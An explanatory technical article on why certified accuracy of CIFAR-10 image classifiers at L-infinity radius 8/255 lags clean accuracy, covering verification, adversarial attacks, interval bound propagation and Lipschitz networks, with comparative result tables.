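# Why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays far below clean accuracy at L-infinity radius 8/255

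## What does it mean to certify an image classifier at radius 8/255?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. For most such networks, someone who knows the network can change its answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. A certificate proves that, for a given picture, no alteration within a given limit changes the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, researchers usually let each pixel value change by at most 8/255. At that limit, the share of pictures that a network provably classifies correctly has stayed under half, while ordinary networks classify about 95 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

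### The images and the permitted changes

CIFAR-10, created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and the test set has 1,000 images of each. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why the radius is written as 8/255.

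A change of 8/255 is therefore eight steps on the original scale, or about 3 per cent of the full range. A value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and each of the 3,072 values may change independently. A plain patch of sky may look slightly grainy, but the ship below it is still easy to recognise. Even counting only whole-number values, a single image can have up to 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted variants, a number with more than 3,700 digits, which is far too many to test one by one.

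The permitted variants of an image x form a box B(x), which contains every image x′ whose values all satisfy |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, where the radius ε is 8/255. If an image consisted of just two values, the box would be a square. The L-infinity norm measures the largest absolute change in any coordinate, so B(x) is the set of images within L-infinity distance ε of x.

An image in the box that the network misclassifies is an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and gave the phenomenon its name.

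The radius 8/255 is a convention. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, and other researchers then regularly tested new attacks on those networks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public ranking of robust classifiers and fixed 8/255 as its L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10. They took their radii from earlier papers, on the understanding that a change within the limit should not alter an image's true class. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of this size are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that the ranking's own attacks produce. This is a fair objection to 8/255 as a model of a real attacker, but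 it matters less for comparing training methods, which mainly requires everyone to use the same radius.

### Scores, margins and attacks

Each layer before the last computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z). The unit is active when its sum is positive, which it leaves unchanged, and inactive when the sum is negative, which it replaces with 0. The last layer produces ten scores, called logits, one for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

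What matters for robustness is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. If y is the correct class and f_j(x) the logit of class j, the logit margin is

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x).

The classifier is correct when the margin is positive. If it gives a photograph of a cat a score of 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and less for everything else, the margin is 0.9, and an attacker has to find a change within the box that reduces the margin to zero.

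The standard tool for the search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss function L, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct class. From a random starting point in the box, the attack repeats the step

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns any value that has left the box to its edge. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 (on the 0–255 scale) in training and up to twenty steps in testing. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, 50.0 per cent after seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent after twenty. Because the measured accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches, Croce and colleagues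 rely on AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

### Three accuracies

Three measurements recur throughout the research, all of them shares of the test set:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.
- Attack-tested accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after every attack that the testers tried.
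- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof covers the entire box.

Behind them stands a quantity that nobody can usually measure directly, the true robust accuracy: the share of images for which the margin really is positive everywhere in the box. The four always fall in the same order:

certified ≤ true robust ≤ attack-tested ≤ clean.

The first inequality holds because a valid proof exists only where the margin is positive throughout the box, so every certified image is truly robust. The second holds because a truly robust image has no misclassified variant in its box for an attack to find. The third holds because the box includes the unaltered image, which an attacker may leave as it is, so an image that the network already misclassifies counts as a failure under attack.

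Attacks therefore give an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound in their ranking because the lower bound is often far below the true value, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind.

A certificate proves that a classifier's prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the prediction is correct and there is a proof that it cannot change within that neighbourhood.

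### The verification problem

To certify an image is to settle one question about a minimum:

is min over x′ in B(x) of m(x′) greater than 0?

If the smallest margin in the box is positive, the classifier predicts the correct class everywhere in the box and the image is certified. If it is negative, the point where the minimum occurs is an adversarial example. In *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) pose the problem separately for each wrong class, which on CIFAR-10 means nine minimisations per image.

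The ReLU units make this hard. Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear on the part of the box where that pattern holds, and linear programming, a standard, fast technique, finds the minimum there. But a network with n such units may have up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that no method can avoid this difficulty in general. It translates 3-SAT, a classic hard problem of logic, into a question about networks. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions, each of which needs at least one of three items to hold. A few ReLU units can encode such a condition. With inputs of 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if none is.

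The original proof did not properly handle real-valued inputs between 0 and 1, and it did not bound how many digits a violating input might need. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixed both gaps and showed that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Deciding whether a violating input exists is therefore NP-complete. A proposed violation can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm decides every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be far easier.

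Incomplete verifiers are faster than exact ones but less precise. Such a verifier replaces the network with a simpler description that includes all of its possible outputs and perhaps some impossible ones, then computes a lower bound on the true minimum margin. If the bound is positive, the image is certified. If it is negative, either the image is vulnerable or the bound is too loose, and the calculation cannot show which. A small network in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows how looseness arises. It has two inputs between −2 and 2, two hidden units a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the output −a − b. The task is to prove that the output always stays above −5. Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, bounds each unit separately. Since a and b can each reach 4, it gives a lower bound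 of −8, and the proof fails. But the two units are never positive together, so the true minimum is −4 and the statement holds. Li and colleagues report a limit on how far fast verifiers can reduce this kind of looseness: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact one would.

Branch and bound turns such loose bounds into a complete method, which decides every case given enough time. It divides the problem into parts, either by cutting the box or by treating a ReLU unit as active in one part and inactive in the other, and computes a bound for each part. It discards every part whose margin has a positive lower bound and keeps dividing the rest until no parts remain or it finds an adversarial example. In the small network, one split is enough. Unit b contributes nothing where x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, and unit a contributes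 nothing where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, so the output is at least −4 in both parts. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in the field's annual contest still use branch and bound, with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

In practice every search has a time limit. For two CIFAR-10 networks built to be provable at 8/255, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left 134 and 132 of the 10,000 test images undecided after 1,000 seconds per image. The first network had a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent. Counting all 134 undecided images as robust would raise that to 36.83 per cent, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures.

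### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues put the worst variant of each image in place of the image itself:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights to minimize the resulting loss. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would require it repeatedly for every image, so all practical methods approximate it.

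They can do so from below or from above. PGD may miss the worst point in the box, so the loss at the point it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Adversarial training minimises this lower bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains how an incomplete verifier gives an upper bound. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, does not change when one subtracts the same number from all ten logits, so one can set the correct class's logit to 0 and every other logit to minus its distance behind the correct one. Replacing those distances with the verifier's lower bounds gives a loss at least as large as any in the box, and certified training minimises that loss.

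The two choices produce different networks. Training that lowers an upper estimate of the worst case also limits the true worst case, whereas a lower estimate may be low only because the attack missed the true maximum. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks well, but according to De Palma, verifiers cannot give strong guarantees for them in reasonable time. Training on the upper estimate reduces accuracy on unaltered images, because it also penalises the network for outputs that the verifier's loose estimate includes but no permitted change to the image can produce. For this reason, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, treat clean and certified accuracy as conflicting goals, with settings in each training method that shift the balance between them.

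### Proofs with and without chance

Only some certificates are proofs in the strict sense. A deterministic verifier never certifies an image that has an adversarial example in its box. The bounds and searches above are deterministic, and so are certificates from Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast their outputs can change. However, many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, while networks run with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues caution that numerical details can change the outcome in cases extremely close to the boundary.

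Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, is probabilistic. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and takes the majority vote as the answer of a new, smoothed classifier. The larger the majority, the larger the radius within which the vote provably cannot change. Nobody can compute the vote exactly, so it has to be estimated from a finite sample, and an unlucky sample can yield a false certificate. Li and colleagues define a probabilistic verifier as one that rejects a vulnerable image with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each answer requires many runs. De Palma notes that smoothing works best for changes measured by Euclidean distance. It suits the L-infinity box at 8/255 poorly because the box's corners lie a Euclidean distance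 of about 1.74 from the centre, more than three times the Euclidean radius of 0.5 that Croce and colleagues use for the same images.

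## How large is the gap, and at which step is accuracy lost?

The highest deterministic certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be 41.78 per cent, which Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues reported in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024) for a 1-Lipschitz network trained partly on generated images. A network not trained for robustness classifies 94.78 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly, according to RobustBench. The gap is 53 points.

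### Splitting the loss

Let A_ord be the clean accuracy of an ordinary network, and let A_clean, A_att and A_cert be the clean, attack-tested and certified accuracy of a network trained to be provable. Then

A_ord − A_cert = (A_ord − A_clean) + (A_clean − A_att) + (A_att − A_cert).

The first bracket is the clean accuracy lost by training the provable network instead of the ordinary one. It is a net figure, because the provable network may correctly classify some images that the ordinary one gets wrong.

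The other two brackets each count images for a single network. The second counts those that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes its answer, so no verifier can certify them. The third counts those on which both the attack and the proof fail, so it is the most that better proofs could add to certified accuracy without changing the network.

### Networks trained with interval bounds

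Kaulen and colleagues retrained four published methods in their own software and measured all three accuracies. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains with interval arithmetic alone, and CROWN-IBP adds tighter bounds at the last layer. SABR and MTL-IBP are later methods that combine intervals with attacks. The table starts from 94.78 per cent, and its last three columns give the loss at each step in percentage points.

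| Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Lost in training | Lost to attack | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.04 | 36.93 | 33.63 | 46.74 | 11.11 | 3.30 |
| CROWN-IBP | 46.83 | 35.68 | 33.13 | 47.95 | 11.15 | 2.55 |
| SABR | 51.67 | 38.77 | 34.47 | 43.11 | 12.90 | 4.30 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.34 | 38.06 | 32.33 | 40.44 | 16.28 | 5.73 |

The certified column comes from CROWN, an incomplete verifier that bounds the logits by linear functions of the pixel values. The attack was presumably PGD, which the same software provides.

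The IBP network classifies 4,804 of the 10,000 images correctly. The attack causes it to misclassify 1,111 of these, and CROWN certifies 3,363 of the remaining 3,693 as robust, leaving 330 undecided. Across the four methods, the training step accounts for 65 to 78 per cent of the total loss of accuracy. A perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points for IBP and 4.3 for SABR. SABR would then reach 38.77 per cent, still 56 points below the ordinary network's clean accuracy.

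The size of the first step depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. The 94.78 per cent figure comes from a WideResNet-28-10, which is much larger than CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network used in most research on certified training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports 91.27 per cent for CNN7 with ordinary training, so about 3.5 points of the first step reflect the smaller network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead compares robust models with the best ordinary classifier on record, at 99.50 per cent, which would make the first step almost five points larger. Training remains the largest of the three losses with any of these baselines.

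### What a stronger verifier recovers

Some images in the table are unproved only because CROWN's bounds were too loose. Mao and colleagues used a complete verifier, MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They also strengthened the attack by combining PGD with the verifier's search for adversarial examples. Their IBP network has 48.51 per cent clean accuracy, 35.48 per cent under attack and 35.28 per cent certified, so only 0.20 percentage points remain unproved. Across the six certified training methods they tested, the unproved share ranges from 0.18 to 0.77 points.

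The certified figure is 1.65 points higher than that of the IBP network in the table, and the attack-tested figure is 1.45 points lower. The networks were trained separately, and repeated training alone can shift results by about half a point. Still, the comparison suggests that loose proofs and missed attacks each account for roughly half of the 3.3 points.

Complete verification raises certified accuracy far less at 8/255 than at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues quote published results from both kinds of verifier for the original MTL-IBP networks, so the verifiers can be compared without retraining. At 8/255, the incomplete verifier certified 34.64 per cent and the complete one 35.44, a gain of 0.8 points. At 2/255, the same change raised the figure from 51.35 to 63.24 per cent, almost 12 points. The choice of verifier also affects the ranking of networks less at 8/255. Among the best MTL-IBP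 settings that Kaulen and colleagues found, the orders given by CROWN and by a complete verifier had a rank correlation of 0.98 at 8/255, where 1 means the same order, but only 0.33 at 2/255.

Sometimes no accuracy is lost at the third step. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests a CROWN-IBP network on 200 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. The network's clean accuracy is 54 per cent. Two verifiers each certify 39.5 per cent, and accuracy under a PGD attack is also 39.5 per cent. The verifiers give a lower bound on robust accuracy and the attack gives an upper bound, so the network's true robust accuracy on this sample is known exactly. But the sample is small, and the full test set could easily include a few images that neither the verifiers nor the attack can decide.

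### The best Lipschitz network

De Palma calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz architecture, holds the record certified accuracy of 41.78 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 54.75 per cent. It loses 40.03 points in training and another 12.97 between clean and certified accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues list only its clean and certified accuracy in their main results, so those results don't show how much of the 12.97 points is due to successful attacks and how much to missing proofs.

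Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that a 1-Lipschitz network's prediction cannot change under any perturbation smaller than half the logit margin. The perturbation can lower the correct class's score by at most its own size, and raise a rival's by at most the same amount. Certification at 8/255 therefore requires a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063. The 12.97 per cent are images that SortNet classifies correctly but with a smaller margin. An attack would probably change the prediction on many of them, but the rule assumes that both scores change as fast as the architecture permits. If they change more slowly, the image may be robust without a certificate.

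SortNet's advantage over interval training comes after the first step, the loss of clean accuracy in training. Trained without generated images, SortNet had 54.84 per cent clean accuracy and 40.39 per cent certified accuracy, a drop of 14.5 points. The MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues has nearly the same clean accuracy, 54.28 per cent, but its certified accuracy is only 35.41 per cent, a drop of 18.9 points.

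### The same network without the demand for proof

Adversarially trained networks keep far more of their clean accuracy, but almost none of their robustness can be proved. So although the first step is large, restoring clean accuracy would not necessarily restore certified accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) make an unusually direct comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They adversarially trained a CNN7 and then used it to teach a second CNN7, the student, which learned to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images while an interval loss kept its robustness provable. At 8/255 the two networks compare as follows, with losses measured from the 91.27 per cent clean accuracy of an ordinary CNN7.

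| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Lost in training | Lost to attack | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 | 17.72 | 31.56 | about 42 |
| Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 37.58 | 17.00 | 0.85 |

The zero is an estimate because Melis and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

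The student's clean accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's, but its accuracy under attack is only 5.3 points lower. Much of the teacher's extra clean accuracy came from images that an attacker could make it misclassify. On this architecture, requiring a proof lowers robust accuracy by at most about six points, from the teacher's 41.99 per cent under attack to the student's 35.84 per cent certified. The loss may be smaller, since 41.99 per cent is only an upper limit on the teacher's robust accuracy.

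Mao and colleagues found an even smaller difference in accuracy under attack. CNN7 trained with plain PGD reached 78.71 per cent clean accuracy and 35.93 per cent under AutoAttack, while their SABR network reached 36.11 per cent under attack with clean accuracy 26 percentage points lower. EDAC, a more recent form of adversarial training, reaches 42.48 per cent under attack.

Recovering clean accuracy within certified training does not help much either. Among the tuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues, one trained with IBP reaches 50.98 per cent clean accuracy and 35.35 per cent certified accuracy, while one trained with SABR reaches 56.06 per cent clean and 34.26 per cent certified. The SABR network loses about five points less clean accuracy in training, but its drop from clean to certified accuracy is about six points larger, so its certified accuracy is about one point lower.

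### The best adversarially trained models

The best attack-tested models are far more accurate than anything built on CNN7. In April 2026 the top model on RobustBench at 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 73.71 per cent under attack. Compared with the ordinary network's 94.78 per cent, it loses 1.1 points in training and about 20 more under attack. No certified accuracy is reported for it, so nobody has proved or disproved its robustness on the remaining 73.71 per cent of images.

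The ranking contains no entries from 2025 or 2026, so it may be out of date. Models also usually lose more clean accuracy than the leader does. Bunzel compared 96 of the ranking's CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 points.

The leader's 73.71 per cent exceeds SortNet's 41.78 by almost 32 points. Only the attack-tested figure can fall when someone devises a better attack, as has happened to several entries:

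- MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading network, scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to the modification reduced that to 73.10. The higher figure still circulates, and Bunzel uses it as the record.
- A network with a neural differential equation as one of its parts fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers added attack images made for the network on which it was based.

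Corrections of this size would not close a gap of 32 points, though they do show how provisional its upper end is.

The gap between the certified and attack-tested records has also widened, from about 26 points in 2021 to about 32 in 2024. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) certified 40.06 per cent with an earlier 1-Lipschitz architecture. The best attack-tested model from that year on RobustBench scores 66.56 per cent. By 2024 the certified record had risen by less than two points and the attack-tested record by more than seven.

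RobustBench also lists one provable network, a five-layer model trained with CROWN-IBP and published in 2020. It has 44.73 per cent clean accuracy, 32.64 under attack and 32.24 proved, and it ranks 92nd of 99. Certification explains at most part of its distance from the leader, because the two networks also differ enormously in size and training data. On CNN7, with size and training data held the same, the best attack-tested result is 42.48 per cent and the best certified result is 35.84, a gap of less than seven points.

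### Other radii and datasets

The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the images and the radius. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with MTL-IBP in five settings, using the same verifier and tuning procedure. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 colour photographs in 200 classes. The last column is certified accuracy divided by the clean accuracy of an ordinary CNN7.

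| Task and radius | Ordinary clean | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.18 | 98.44 | 98.37 | 99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 71% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 | 39% |

Later work has raised some of these figures, but the overall pattern is the same. Melis and colleagues reach a certified accuracy of 65.08 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 93.98 per cent on MNIST at 0.3, and Kaulen and colleagues reach 30.67 per cent on TinyImageNet.

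The two CIFAR-10 rows use the same images and architecture, so comparing them isolates the effect of the radius. When the radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255, the loss in training rises from 12.5 to 37.0 points, the loss to attack rises from 11.1 to 18.3, and the unproved remainder shrinks from 3.3 to 0.6. Almost all of the extra loss at 8/255 therefore comes from images that the network gets wrong, with or without an attack.

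The radius alone does not determine the difficulty. On MNIST each pixel may change by 0.3, more than nine times as much as 8/255, yet the total loss in accuracy is still under six points. Certified training does not reduce robustness to attack at that radius. The student model of Melis and colleagues classifies 94.64 per cent of the images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 93.83 per cent for its adversarially trained teacher.

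More classes make the task harder at a fixed radius. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes. At 8/255, Altstidl and colleagues reach 17.28 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 with SortNet and generated images. The best adversarially trained model in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking has 75.22 per cent clean accuracy and 42.66 per cent accuracy under attack. The best certified accuracy is about 40 per cent of the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, compared with 57 per cent on CIFAR-10.

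## How does interval bound propagation train a provable network?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes lower and upper bounds on the value of every unit in a network as the image varies within the L-infinity radius. The bounds at the last layer guarantee a minimum logit margin, and training adjusts the weights to raise that minimum. Kaulen and colleagues report that state-of-the-art certified training still relies on IBP, although Lipschitz networks do better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

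### From pixel intervals to a loss

Each input pixel value xᵢ has the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, which is easiest to handle as a centre μ = xᵢ and a half-width r = ε. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules for passing intervals from layer to layer.

An affine layer, such as a convolution, computes Wz + b from its inputs z, where W holds the weights and b the constants. Its intervals have

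centre: W μ + b
half-width: |W| r

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. An input that can deviate by 0.1 moves the sum by up to 0.2 if its weight is 2, and by just as much if its weight is −2. In the worst case all the inputs deviate in the harmful direction at once, so the deviations add up.

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the output interval. The interval [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3], and [−3, −1] becomes [0, 0].

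These steps repeat up to the last layer. Gowal and colleagues then compute a lower limit on the correct class's margin over each rival directly from the intervals of the last hidden units, since each margin is a weighted sum of those units. This gives a tighter result than computing an interval for each of the ten logits and comparing the lower end for the correct class with the upper ends for the others. Suppose a single hidden unit h lies in [1, 3], and the logits are 2h for the correct class and h for a rival. The separate logit intervals are [2, 6] and [1, 3], which allow a margin as low as 2 − 3 = −1. But the margin is 2h − h = h, which is at least 1.

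If m_j is the lower limit found for the margin over class j, the IBP loss is the cross-entropy computed on these limits:

L_IBP = log( 1 + sum over j ≠ y of exp(−m_j) ).

This is an upper bound on the worst-case loss because no m_j exceeds the true margin anywhere in the box. The m_j are valid lower bounds on the margin because the input intervals contain every permitted image by definition, and if one layer's intervals contain every value that layer can produce, the next layer's do too.

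Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP bounds each neuron independently, so usually no single perturbation produces the combined bounds. Generally, therefore, no image produces L_IBP exactly.

The calculation needs two matrix products per affine layer, one for the centres and one for the half-widths, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training set for a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps 8.5 seconds.

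Standard training software can also differentiate every operation involved. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole calculation as a second ReLU network of the same depth. Its inputs are the two extreme images, x − ε and x + ε, and its outputs are the limits m_j. This second network classifies an image correctly if and only if intervals certify the original network on that image, so training it for ordinary accuracy trains the original network for certified accuracy.

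### A true statement that intervals cannot prove

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2, and each can vary within a radius of 0.1. Its two hidden units are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its output is the first unit minus the second. The output is the margin in a two-class problem, so a proof must show that it is positive throughout the box of inputs within that radius.

The first input lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the second in [0.1, 0.3]. The hidden units have centres 1.2 and 0.8, and both have half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Their intervals are [1.0, 1.4] and [0.6, 1.0]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output has centre 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and half-width 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so its interval is [0, 0.8]. The proof fails because the lower end is not above zero.

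Yet the statement is true, because the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which ranges only from 0.2 to 0.6. The output could reach 0 only if the first unit were at its minimum of 1.0, which requires x₁ = 0.9, while the second was at its maximum of 1.0, which requires x₁ = 1.1. The two intervals leave out the fact that both units depend on the same x₁.

The loose bound also inflates the loss. On the unaltered input, the margin is 0.4 and the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.513. In the true worst case, the margin is 0.2 and the cross-entropy is 0.598. IBP computes the loss from a margin of 0, which gives 0.693, so training would penalise this network for an outcome that cannot occur.

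If all the units between two successive weight matrices W₁ and W₂ are active, the true half-width of the output is |W₂W₁|r, but interval propagation gives |W₂||W₁|r. The two are equal only if no positive and negative contributions from different paths cancel. In the example, the influence of x₁ cancels completely, but the interval bound includes it twice.

The excess width grows with depth. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) analysed layers that only apply a random rotation to their input. With n units per layer, each layer multiplies the interval widths by about √(2n/π), although the tightest box around the true outputs doesn't keep growing. For 100 units the factor is about 8, so after five layers the intervals are more than 30,000 times as wide as at the start, when intervals about 8 times as wide would contain the true outputs. Krukowski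 and colleagues conclude that IBP fails to certify normally trained networks, though it gives reasonable estimates for networks trained with it.

### Earlier methods with tighter bounds

Such loose bounds were a good reason to look for tighter ones, and the first researchers to train provable networks did so. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) took all the outputs a network can produce from inputs in a box and enclosed them in a larger convex set. They obtained the bound from linear programming. Any feasible solution to a related problem, the dual, gives a valid bound, so they didn't have to solve the program fully for every image.

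Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) made abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs by following sets of possible values instead of single ones, differentiable so that it could serve as a training loss. They tried both plain intervals and zonotopes, shapes that preserve some of the dependence between units. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) report in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* that the earliest attempts at provable training used networks with at most two convolutional layers.

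Tighter bounds took longer to compute. In the MNIST timing above, a faster, approximate version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes per pass, compared with 3.5 seconds for IBP. It also did poorly at large radii. At 8/255, its best published result on CIFAR-10 was 28.67 per cent clean accuracy and 21.78 per cent certified accuracy.

### The original training recipe

Gowal and colleagues showed that plain intervals could do better, provided that training began gently. Their loss combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with the IBP loss:

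L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_IBP.

Training begins in the ordinary way, with κ = 1 and a radius of 0. After a warm-up period, the radius rises gradually to its target while κ falls to 0.5 or 0. A higher final κ favours clean accuracy over certified accuracy.

Training on CIFAR-10 took 3,200 epochs, or passes through the training set, on 32 of Google's TPU cores. About 160 epochs were for the warm-up and 1,600 for raising the radius. The final training radius was 8.8/255, 10% above the test radius, because training at a slightly larger radius generalised better.

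The gradual increase is essential. When Gowal and colleagues omitted it on MNIST at radius 0.4, no network exceeded 11.35 per cent accuracy, which is about what guessing would achieve. The other choices helped less, especially on larger networks. On the smallest network, computing the margin directly instead of bounding the logits improved certified accuracy by 3.88 points, using cross-entropy instead of softplus loss improved it by 4.42 points, and making both changes improved it by 5.15 points.

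At 8/255, their best CIFAR-10 network had 49.49 per cent clean accuracy and 34.77 per cent accuracy under a PGD attack. A complete verifier, with a limit of ten minutes per image and a linear program as a fallback, certified 32.04 per cent, and intervals alone certified 31.56 per cent. Training had evidently produced weights for which the interval bounds were nearly tight, although they are very loose for ordinary networks. At 2/255, where the trained networks were less suited to intervals, intervals certified 44.12 per cent and the complete verifier certified 50.02 per cent.

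After corresponding with Gowal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues reported that the network behind the 8/255 result had needed an adversarial training loss, based on PGD, in addition to IBP. Without it, certified accuracy was 26.48 per cent with intervals and 27.09 per cent with the complete verifier. About five points of the published figure therefore came from the attack, which later methods deliberately brought back. Zhang and colleagues reran IBP without the attack in the same code, with smaller batches and a later learning-rate reduction. They certified 27.32 per cent with a final κ of 0.5 and 29.19 per cent with a final κ of 0, but the second setting lowered clean accuracy from 50.99 to 41.57 per cent.

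Theory does not guarantee that IBP training will succeed at a radius of 8/255. Wang and colleagues proved that it reaches zero training error with high probability for a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, two classes and a small enough radius. But the permitted radius shrinks with the cube of the number of training images, which puts it far below 8/255 for a training set of 50,000. Their proof does not cover larger radii, however wide the network is.

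### CROWN-IBP: tighter bounds at the start

According to Zhang and colleagues, training with IBP alone often diverges. The initial weights produce very loose intervals, so the IBP loss is huge and gives the optimiser little useful direction. Slowly raising the radius eases this problem but doesn't remove it. Their method, CROWN-IBP, computes tighter bounds early in training and switches to interval bounds once the weights produce tighter intervals.

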